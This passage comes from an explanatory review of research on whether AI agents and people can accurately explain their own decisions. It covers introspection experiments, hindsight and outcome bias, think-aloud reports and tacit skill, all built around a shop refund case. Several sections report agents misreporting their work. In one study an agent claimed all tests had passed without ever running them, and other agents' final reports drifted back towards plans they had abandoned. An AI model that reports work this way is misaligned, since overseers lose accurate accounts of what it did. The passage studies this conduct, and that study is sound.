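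Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0 percent against 42.8 percent for the diabetes dataset. Several models scored below zero, including Gemma 3 12B at −30.4 percent. Mayne and colleagues warn against reading much into differences between datasets, because the datasets vary in difficulty and other respects. Still, the result is a bad sign for the refund agent, since waiving a rule for an angry customer looks more like a moral dilemma than a diagnosis based on blood sugar.

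Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. The dilemma with the men and women is consistent with models hiding their prejudices, but the other datasets mostly are not. In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age made a highly misleading explanation no more likely. In the breast cancer data, changing whether the patient had received radiotherapy made one 83 percent more likely.

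### How much of the gain needs the model itself

Explanations might help a predictor without containing any self-knowledge. For example, any sensible account of why a patient has heart disease reminds the reader which symptoms matter. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, then measured again how much the explanations improved prediction.

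| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A case from the employment data shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet's listed her low salary, junior position, age and education. The researchers then gave both models a similar employee with more education and longer service, and the models disagreed. All five predictors guessed the model's new answer correctly after reading its own explanation, and wrongly after reading the other model's.

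The advantage is statistically solid in every family, and Mayne and colleagues treat it as evidence of privileged access, but it is small. Another model's explanation provided between 88 and 95 percent of the gain, even though that model was only giving its own reasons for the same answer and had not studied how the first model behaved. An investigator who could examine fifty earlier refunds would be better informed, and the advantage over her inferences might shrink or vanish.

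The source of the advantage is also unsettled. Part of it could come from a model rereading its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models write none and still showed the advantage, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off. In a summary of the work for LessWrong, an online forum, Mayne and colleagues add that models may be able to introspect, or may just have learned facts about themselves during training. The difference matters for the shop because a model that has learned that it tends to be lenient can say so about any refund. This would help the manager predict the next hundred cases, but it would not show what happened with the kettle.

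### Better readers and harder questions

Explanations helped the weaker predictors more. The two strongest predictors in the study improved by about 5 percentage points, and the other three by 11 or 12. Without explanations, all five predicted a change too often. When the model gave the same answer to both cases, they predicted different answers 17 to 39 percent of the time. Explanations roughly halved this error for most of them. Some of the benefit therefore came from correcting an error that a more capable reader may not make. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that models acting as predictors can bypass the explanation altogether.

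The readers of explanations in a shop are people, as they were in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). In that study, 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer a yes-or-no question after seeing its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be luck. But average confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of that increase may come from seeing the same question a second time.

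Their written comments suggest why. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also determined the next answer, and misled people when they offered a persuasive detail irrelevant to it. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic. Models given the same task gained far more than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, and their guesses matched the volunteers' only about 60 percent of the time. Results from model predictors, including those of Mayne and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to how much a manager would learn.

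Harder questions reduce the gain further. In the datasets that Mayne and colleagues used, the description lists every feature that could matter, and the reader needs to know only which ones counted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes and oddities in open-ended conversations, where the cause can be almost anything. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Hardly anyone would think of the names as a cause without testing them.

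For behaviour of this kind, explanations from models with no special training did not help any of five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a difference in tasks may explain why the earlier result was positive. Their predictors also had more information to begin with, since they saw the full conversation and not just a one-word answer. An investigator with an agent's transcript is in much the same position as these predictors.

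Two other lines of work test how closely explanations match what produced the answer. Nguyen and colleagues test sufficiency, meaning whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the output. They have the model generate alternative inputs that fit its explanation. In the refund case, the agent might write twenty emails about late parcels, some threatening and some polite. If it would refund some of these customers and refuse others, lateness alone was not sufficient. Explanations were generally insufficient by this measure, and a model's score had little relation to its size or accuracy. These results are compatible with a positive NSG, because an explanation can remove a third of a predictor's errors and still leave the other two thirds.

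Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, estimate how much each part of a question contributed to a model's answer and to its explanation, then check whether the two rankings agree. The rankings often disagree, so the words that most influenced the answer are not the ones that most influenced the explanation. An earlier version, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), covers more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations, though from only two models. It also reports that agreement had little to do with whether the answer was correct. The estimates of influence are approximate, so part of the mismatch could be measurement error. But these figures give a manager no reason to trust a model's explanation of a refund because the refund was correct.

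### Testing for access directly

A more direct test gives the outsider the same behavioural evidence that the model has. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first one's behaviour. If both models were relying only on those facts, they should have predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The first model did better, which Binder and colleagues take as evidence that it had information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal.

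Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that two models differ in their original training and in how they learn, so one could be better at predicting the first model for those reasons alone. They tested models on grammar without training them further. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which gives researchers a measure of its linguistic knowledge that does not depend on its answers. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with these probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

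*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), also co-written by Song, tested whether models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into their choice of words. The models wrote sentences, such as a factual or a crazy one about elephants or unicorns, and then judged the setting. Any reader could guess from a wild sentence that the temperature was high, so a correct judgment need not mean that the model senses its own state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, reports that the models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models. The clerk would be in the same position if she inferred from her own angry email that she must have been upset.

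Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to rule out this kind of inference by changing the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he finds the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adds it while the model works. He tells the model that this may happen and asks whether it notices anything. Sometimes the model reports an injected thought and names the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did so before it had written anything about the concept that it could have used as a clue. But *Latent Introspection* (2026) gives the detection rate for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as only about 20 percent. Lindsey also cautions that some of what the model added, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishment.

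Others have since repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that the results depended heavily on the wording of the question, though some evidence of introspection remained after their controls. They argue that models can detect that something has happened without being able to tell what. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also distinguishes detecting an injection from identifying it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a more sceptical study, compared changes to a model's internal activity with matching changes to the text it was reading. The models could not reliably tell the two apart, so they may have detected an anomaly without recognising that it was in their own internal activity.

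Even on the favourable reading, noticing a foreign pattern one time in five shows only that some internal states can influence what a model reports. It does not show that an agent can identify which of several ordinary considerations led it to pay. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models looked unreliable at a related skill, naming a change to the question that would reverse their own answer, though *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found larger models better at it.

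### Training a model to describe itself

People can learn to report their decision rules more accurately, and perhaps models can too. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues used a method much like one used earlier on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. They trained models to make choices that gave a certain weight to each attribute of the options (for the refund agent, these might be the delay, the price and the customer's tone). They then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute and compared the answers with the weights behind the models' choices.

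The weights were random, so a model could not infer them from common sense about what people prefer. The researchers also asked about the weights in a separate conversation, where a model could not look back at its choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* gives the correlations between reported and actual weights as 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models. When models without the training guessed the same weights, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports, which improved their accuracy, even for decisions they had not learned in the experiment.

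These are among the best results for self-description, but the researchers acknowledge that training a model to weigh delay heavily may also store the fact that it does so. The model could then recite this fact without monitoring any decision, as a clerk might repeat what she had learned about herself on a training course. Her report would be accurate as long as she behaved as usual, but wrong about the one afternoon when the threat unsettled her.

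Later studies trained models on more varied behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues showed models tens of thousands of tested changes to their own past conversations and trained them to say whether each change would alter what they had done. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of conversation not seen in training. But Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on these models and just read the same conversations, did about as well. In a further test, two small models learned to predict their own and each other's behaviour from equal amounts of data, and neither was better at predicting itself. Li and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, in the narrower setting of planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, and suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more data.

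Training models to write open explanations worked less well. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger of their two main models correctly judged whether a hint was responsible 68 percent of the time, up from 59 percent. The smaller one did not improve. On the more varied behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific causes and were often wrong. Success with hints may be a poor guide to success on other behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), by Hase and Potts, gained 35 percentage points on hinted questions but only 2 on a broader set.

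The choice of reward also matters. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well it helps an outsider predict the model. An agent that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" would score well if it said so, even though the rule is bad, because others could then predict its mistakes. Admoni and colleagues rewarded explanations that drew on the same parts of the question as the answer did. This narrowed the gap without making the answers less accurate, while ordinary training on the same examples narrowed it much less. Neither method trains a model to be honest about something it has a reason to hide.

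Training a model to explain its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the model may learn to describe an earlier version of itself. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) uses this to test for privileged access. As training changed the models' behaviour, their explanations matched the new behaviour more closely than the old behaviour they were learning to describe, even though nobody had given them examples of the change. Memorised descriptions would have matched the old behaviour. Of the evidence from training, this result is the hardest to explain without some connection between what a model does and what it says about itself.

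### From single answers to a day's work

Nearly all of these experiments concern one short decision, such as a diagnosis, a yes-or-no answer or a judgement about a sentence. The refund agent works in several steps, and each may depend on what it found in the previous one. An explanation that is right about the final payment could still be wrong about why the agent checked the delivery date.

About 9 percent of the conversations in the main collection that Karvonen and colleagues used came from agents at work, and in one of them a detail in a tool's instructions caused the agent's choice. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma used a tool to look up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name was the default setting in the instructions for a different tool, and when the researchers changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing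 xqc. An observer would naturally suppose that Gemma had picked a well-known example, since xqc is a famous streamer.

Explanations of longer jobs leave out most of the steps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' plans and final reports with records of their actions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, regardless of how the job went. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report shifted back towards the plan. If the refund agent had planned to apply the 30-day rule and then abandoned it, its closing note might be closer to that plan than to what it did.

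This comparison shows that the reports are thin, but they could still contain something the record lacks. To find out, the shop could borrow the method of Mayne and colleagues. One person would read the transcripts of twenty refunds and predict the agent's next twenty decisions. A second person would do the same but also read the agent's explanations. The explanations would be worth collecting if the second person predicted better. This test is harder to pass than most published ones, because the transcript already contains the steps the agent took and often its chain of thought.

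## Hindsight, memory and the moment at which the account is given

The investigator questions the clerk and the agent a month after the refunds, when the manager has already approved both. By then the clerk knows how the case ended and has had time to forget the rest. Three different things can alter her account:

- Hindsight bias makes an outcome look foreseeable to someone who knows it. The clerk says it was obvious all along that the 30 days should run from delivery.
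- Outcome bias makes people judge a decision by its result. The clerk says she made the right call, because the manager approved it.
- Reconstructive memory fills a gap with what probably happened, and the result feels like remembering. The clerk recalls checking the delivery date before she made up her mind, when in fact she checked it afterwards.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes hindsight bias, in which people revise how likely the outcome seemed, from outcome bias, in which they revise how good the decision seems, even if they knew the probabilities all along. A manager who calls the refund a lucky gamble but still praises the clerk for it shows only outcome bias. People can also fill gaps in their memory without knowing the outcome, though they often use the outcome to fill them.

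### Knowing how it ended

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and gave the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the true one, so most of these students were told something false.

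Students who had read no outcome gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory on average. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57 percent, although everyone was told to base their estimates on the passage. In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, an outcome seemed more likely to those who had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of the claim that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 5.78 if they had read of a British victory and 4.11 if they had read of a Gurka one. This result bears most directly on the refund, because the investigator wants to know which facts mattered. Once the manager has approved the refund, the delivery date looks decisive and the threat incidental, whatever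 weight each had at the time.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still rated its likelihood 9.2 points too high. Students who guessed how uninformed people had answered overshot by 8.7 points. So a clerk can't correct her account by trying to ignore the outcome, and an investigator can't correct it by imagining herself in the clerk's place. Memory shifts the same way. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. They later remembered giving higher estimates than they really had for events they believed had happened.

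Fischhoff concedes that some of the change could be legitimate learning, since a Gurka victory is some evidence that the mountain climate mattered. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replication studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, and two failed ones.

Later work suggests that hindsight bias has parts that can vary independently. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who had judged an outcome with hindsight lowered their estimate from 58.9 to 49.2 percent when asked for a foresight judgement, so they could partly adjust. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, outcomes seemed less foreseeable and less inevitable after people learned them, the reverse of the usual finding. But people's memory of what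 they had expected still shifted towards what happened, and an interviewer depends on that memory.

### Judging the decision by its result

Professional reviewers show outcome bias too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the versions into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists who did not know the purpose of the study.

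In 15 of the 21 pairs, the anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Overall, the share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent one became temporary.

Every patient in those cases came to some harm, but *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a set of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes an older test that also has a good outcome. In it, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that carries a stated risk of death. On a scale from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one), people rated the decision 1.66 on average if the patient lived and 0.88 if he died, so the average rating was lower after a death but still favourable. Outcomes matter even less in some settings. When researchers altered the outcomes of malpractice cases, the physicians who reviewed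 them barely changed their view on whether the patient should have seen a specialist, but their view changed substantially when the patient's initial presentation was different.

### How a workaround turns into a plan

Researchers who study work that goes right choose cases by their outcome, so the people they interview already know that the work succeeded. Suppose the clerk paid for the kettle on impulse, meaning to ask the manager about it, but forgot. She has a reason to recall her hesitation if the manager objects. If the manager approves, nothing reminds her of it, and a month later she says that she noticed the delivery date, saw that the 30 days should run from it, and paid.

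Her account now presents the workaround as a plan, and the shop may copy it. It may tell every clerk to count from delivery, even though the first refund was harmless because the sum was small. The listener can also contribute to this distortion. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper in 2003 quotes safety researchers who warn that reviewers who know the outcome overlook the dilemmas, uncertainties and trade-offs that practitioners faced. Safety-II researchers hope to hear about these very difficulties.

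Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied how people use machines, argued in the 1980s that such retelling is normal. She held that people draw on plans as they improvise, and that their work looks like the execution of a plan largely because they reconstruct it that way afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* tested her idea on coding agents. Across 2,327 sessions, agents that had departed further from their plans tended to write reports that favoured those plans more, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.55.

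Some of the reports also claimed unchecked successes. In one, the agent said that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. These agents wrote their reports at the end of the job, so the drift can't be explained by memory fading over a month. The study does not establish the cause, but suggests that training may favour coherent stories or that the agents may use the plan as an outline when they summarise.

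### Speaking while working and reporting afterwards

One way to avoid hindsight is to collect the account before there is an outcome. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that critics of introspection had lumped together several kinds of verbal report that deserve different degrees of trust.

Someone who thinks aloud says whatever passes through her mind as she works, without trying to explain it. The clerk might mutter "day 36, so no… oh, it only came on day 13… she's furious". Someone who reports afterwards has to retrieve those thoughts from memory, which works best straight after a short task. Someone who explains why she acted has to go further and find or create reasons that may never have crossed her mind. An investigator who asks "why did you depart from the policy?" is asking for this kind of explanation.

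Thinking aloud would be a poor method if talking changed the work. In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who thought aloud with people who worked in silence. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than silent workers, and every kind of reporting tended to slow people down.

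The improvement is a drawback for an investigator, who wants to see ordinary work, because a clerk who must justify each refund as she makes it may start choosing whatever is easiest to defend. The average effect of nearly zero may also hide exceptions, since some experiments have found that talking makes people worse at recognising faces or solving problems that need a flash of insight. The meta-analysis also does not show that people thinking aloud report all their thoughts, since they can leave some out without performing any differently. The clerk could be swayed by the threat without mentioning it.

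### What a model can read when it answers

A language model draws its answer from its training and from the text in its context. Any notes that an agent keeps between jobs also reach the model as text. The counterpart of the clerk's memory is therefore the text in the model's context when the investigator asks her question. Three situations are common.

An investigator may ask for the model's account at the end of the run, while the full transcript is still in place. The model can then read every message and tool result, and its earlier chain of thought if the software has kept it. No detail has faded, but the transcript can also influence what the model writes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that leaving a failed tool call and its error message in the transcript made all six of the small models tested more likely to write the same call again. They reproduced it exactly in 19 percent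 of cases, against none before the failure. The models could get some information from the error message, but the tendency to copy text already in the transcript outweighed it. If a refund agent has closed a case with "refunded owing to late delivery", its answer to the investigator may reflect that line more than the decision itself.

An investigator may question the model about a run a month later, in a new session. If she loads the same text, in the same layout, into the same version of the model, the delay makes no difference, because the model works from that text just as it would have at the end of the run. In practice, the developer may have replaced the model, the software may have discarded the chain of thought, or the investigator may paste in the record as a document to discuss. The model's answer is then an inference from the record, much like an outside observer's.

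The third situation is the closest to forgetting. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the software may replace the early part of the transcript with a summary. If the summary reads "customer complained, parcel late, refunded", it omits the threat, and when the investigator asks about it, the agent can only guess or say that it has no record of one. The clerk may sense that she has forgotten something, whereas a summary need not mark what it leaves out. But the shop can keep the original transcript, see exactly what was left out and put it back, which nobody can do for the clerk.

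### When the summary knows the outcome

If the agent condenses its record after learning the result, hindsight can enter the record itself. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested something close to this with the lessons that some agents write for their own later use. The experiment covered 256 invented situations and 11 models:

1. An agent has two tools for a recurring task, and a log of past runs shows that one is more reliable.
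2. In a scripted run the agent uses the better tool. The researcher decides whether it succeeds or hits a passing error.
3. A model reads the run and writes a lesson from it.
4. A fresh session of the same model reads the lesson, the log and the result of the run, and picks a tool for the next run.

After a chance failure, readers of the lesson picked the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for readers of an irrelevant note, even though the lesson added no observation to those in the log and the reported result. The rate was 39.1 percent for Qwen 3.8 Max and zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Some of these choices were defensible, because a reader could suspect that the better tool had developed a fault when the log did not specify that failures were independent of one another. The effect was about four times as large in those cases, but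 a smaller effect remained where the log ruled out such a fault.

Nakayashiki also tried the opposite case, in which the worse tool succeeded by luck. The lessons from those runs had almost no effect. After reading them, 0.4 percent of readers chose the worse tool, compared with 0.3 percent after reading the irrelevant note. So the experiment doesn't support the fear that agents will turn lucky successes into bad rules, at least when they have a reliable log to check the rules against, though a shop's refund agent would rarely have one.

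In one variation, telling the lesson-writer to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand lowered the rate after a chance failure from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. As with Fischhoff's students, the instruction to disregard the outcome only partly worked. Giving the lesson-writer the same instructions after success and failure, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1 percent.

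### The chain of thought as thinking aloud

A chain of thought is the closest thing to thinking aloud among the records an agent leaves. The model writes it during the work, before there is an outcome, and usually not in response to an interviewer's question.

Ericsson and Simon's method depends on talk being a by-product of thinking, so that the clerk would make the same decision in silence. A model's chain of thought, however, can be part of the computation, which is why Hao and colleagues could change models' answers by planting a reason in it. An agent that had to decide without writing anything first might decide differently. In this respect a chain of thought is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud, and people who had to explain themselves also performed differently.

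A reason in the chain of thought has one advantage over anything the clerk says in an interview, because it was written early enough to affect the payment, even if it did not.

### Telling a model how things turned out

To repeat Fischhoff's experiment on self-explanations, a researcher would take one decision by an agent and ask several copies of the model to explain it. Before explaining, some copies would be told that the decision had turned out well, some that it had turned out badly, and the rest would be told nothing about the outcome. Few published experiments come close to this design. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, models explained their guesses after learning the right answer, but each session produced only one explanation, so there was no earlier explanation to compare it with.

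In most of the related work, models judge other people's decisions or estimate facts. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments on models including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. One tested how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility, and Nakayashiki reports much larger effects in the models than in people. Those models are now several generations old. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a simpler test, which counts a model as biased if its estimate moves towards the true value after it is shown that value.

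Other researchers tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date, much as Fischhoff told students to ignore the outcome. In *ExAnte* (2026), models often used later knowledge anyway, and Ding, Wu and colleagues describe the same failure in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026). Telling an agent to forget that the manager approved is therefore unlikely to stop the approval from influencing its account.

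Hindsight could improve an explanation while making it less accurate as an account of what happened. In a medical experiment in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), models either requested evidence about a patient step by step or selected the most useful evidence after seeing all the results. The first approach succeeded in 52.5 percent of cases, even with twelve requests, compared with 77.3 percent for the second. A model asked afterwards which finding was decisive may therefore name one it would not have looked for.

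### Asking before the outcome is known

An investigator can restore an agent's run to a state before the outcome and question the agent there. The text given to the restored model contains nothing about the manager's approval, whereas Fischhoff's students had read the outcome and could not set it aside. For the clerk, the nearest substitutes are thinking aloud and notes made at the time. Someone has to arrange both before anyone knows that the case will be of interest.

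Even when the outcome has been removed from the transcript, it may still influence the model's account. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that is told it is September 2008 and asked for trading ideas. The model may use training data about the months that followed without saying so. The benchmark measures this tendency in 15 models. A manager's view of a particular kettle is unlikely to be in any training data, unless the shop has since trained the model on its refund records. The investigator should also check that the agent doesn't load later notes about the case from a memory file.

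Her question can also reveal the outcome. "Why did you depart from the policy?" shows that someone regards the refund as a departure. Asking what the agent is about to do and what it is considering would reveal less. If she asks before the payment, the question may change the decision, as explaining aloud can for people, so she should ask a copy and leave the original run alone. If she asks after the payment but before the manager's review, she avoids hindsight, but the model still has a choice to justify that it has already made.

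Even a well-timed answer may describe something the agent knew but didn't use. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents that moved around a grid with walls and doors. It returned to moments when an agent had made a mistake, showed the model varying amounts of its original reasoning without the final move, and asked about the agent's surroundings. In all three cases where the agent had walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the chosen direction was blocked. Three cases are very few, but they show how the method can mislead. A refund agent questioned just before the payment might correctly report that the parcel came late, and then pay because of the threat.

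## Tacit skill: competence that cannot be put into words

Asking at the right moment helps only if the speaker can then put the answer into words. Suppose the investigator interrupts the clerk halfway through the kettle refund and asks how she can tell that the customer is upset and not bluffing. The clerk is honest, has forgotten nothing and doesn't know how the case will end, but all she can say is that you get a feel for it. She has tacit skill, which is competence that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words.

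Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, brought the idea to wide attention in the 1950s and 1960s with the remark that we can know more than we can tell. In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side. How sharply she must turn at a given speed can be calculated with a formula from physics, but few cyclists know it, and memorising it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

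The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), separated three things that the word "tacit" covers:

- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could state but hasn't, perhaps because nobody asked or because she assumes that everyone knows it. The clerk may always count the 30 days from delivery and never think to mention it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in a trained body and brain. It is hard to describe, and a description doesn't enable the listener to do the task. Cycling is the standard case, and the clerk's feel for angry messages may be another.
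- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living or working in that group. No description conveys it, because part of the knowledge is seeing how it applies to a case that nobody has described. The clerk knows how far her shop likes its rules bent because she has watched what colleagues do and what the manager lets pass.

If the clerk has simply never mentioned something, an investigator can learn it by asking a good question. Understanding her feel for angry messages would take observation or experiment, and the investigator might have to work in the shop for a while to learn how flexible the rules are.

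### How much experts leave out

Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, claim that experts omit about 70 percent of the decisions they make when they describe their work. Writers on training often broaden this to about 70 percent of what experts do. Johnson (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also gives a looser version, "up to 40–70% of key steps or cues", without naming a source.

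Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly detailed interviews, for breaking a skilled job into its steps and decisions. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury to the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids to hand, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview. The unaided surgeons left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps. The paper also reports that the interview was about 70 percent more complete and accurate than the other descriptions. This second figure is a different measure and depends on a single surgeon.

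Maura Sullivan and colleagues gave a fuller breakdown in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). They filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed those surgeons and three others, and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. They counted a listed step as omitted if a surgeon didn't mention it while teaching.

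| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The last figure is based on only three surgeons and five decisions. The surgeons also explained how to carry out only 13 percent of the actions on the list, so a student would often have heard what to do but not how.

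In the later interviews, the same surgeons described 20 of the 46 steps when they talked freely and 31 when the interviewer prompted them. With prompting, they supplied 11 of the 26 missing steps. They could already put those 11 into words, so in Collins's terms this part of the gap was relational.

The way researchers compile such a list limits what it can measure. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes the process for the same operation at the same university. Six trauma surgeons separately answered questions about the goal, the equipment, the reasons for and against operating, the actions, and the conditions for choosing each alternative. Each surgeon corrected the write-up of their own interview. The researchers then merged the six documents into one and sent it to all six surgeons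 for revision.

Every step on the list is therefore one that at least one surgeon could describe. If none of them could describe a step, leaving it out would not count as an omission. These omission rates mostly measure knowledge that experts can state but don't, and capture almost none of the knowledge that no expert can state. The rates may also be too high, because a surgeon who works slightly differently from her colleagues appears to omit steps that she never takes.

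The omitted steps seem to matter. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to ordinary teaching or to teaching based on the list. Raters who did not know who had received which teaching scored the students as they performed the operation on a model. They gave the group taught from the list 17.75 out of 19 and the other group 15.14. The scoring sheet came from the same list, which favoured the group that had learned from it. The two groups did about equally well on a knowledge test.

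A stricter test compares what people say with what they did. Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, studied people with varying research experience as they designed experiments and evaluated the results. They clearly described their general strategy, such as starting from a strong prediction and interpreting the results in light of it, but omitted at least 48 percent of the steps they had taken. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is*, used simulated experiments and found participants' explanations largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more common where participants used abstract processes, such as sizing up a situation, more often.

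The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic. A beginner attends to every step and can report it, but after some years the steps merge and the expert no longer attends to each one. If an interviewer asks about one of these steps, the expert has no memory of it and can only infer what she must have done.

### A model that adds one way and explains another

A language model may have skills that it can't describe, and the clearest example is simple arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced the internal activity behind particular answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released the year before. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of its computation estimated the total, while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, much as if it had memorised a table. The model combined these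 results to get 95, which is not how children learn to add at school.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers had traced a different one.

The mismatch makes sense because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training rewarded it for producing the right next piece of text, and for sums, a mixture of estimation and lookup did that. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain addition, and nobody had written down the model's own method. Nothing in ordinary training forces the explanation to match the method. Similarly, an outsider with the right instruments can describe what the cyclist does better than she can.

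The comparison with an agent's work is limited because the model gave the sum at once, without writing any working. A model that writes the sum out column by column can actually use the schoolbook method. An agent's account of steps it wrote out may therefore be more accurate than its account of a judgement it made in one go, such as whether a message sounds threatening.

### Naming a habit that nobody described

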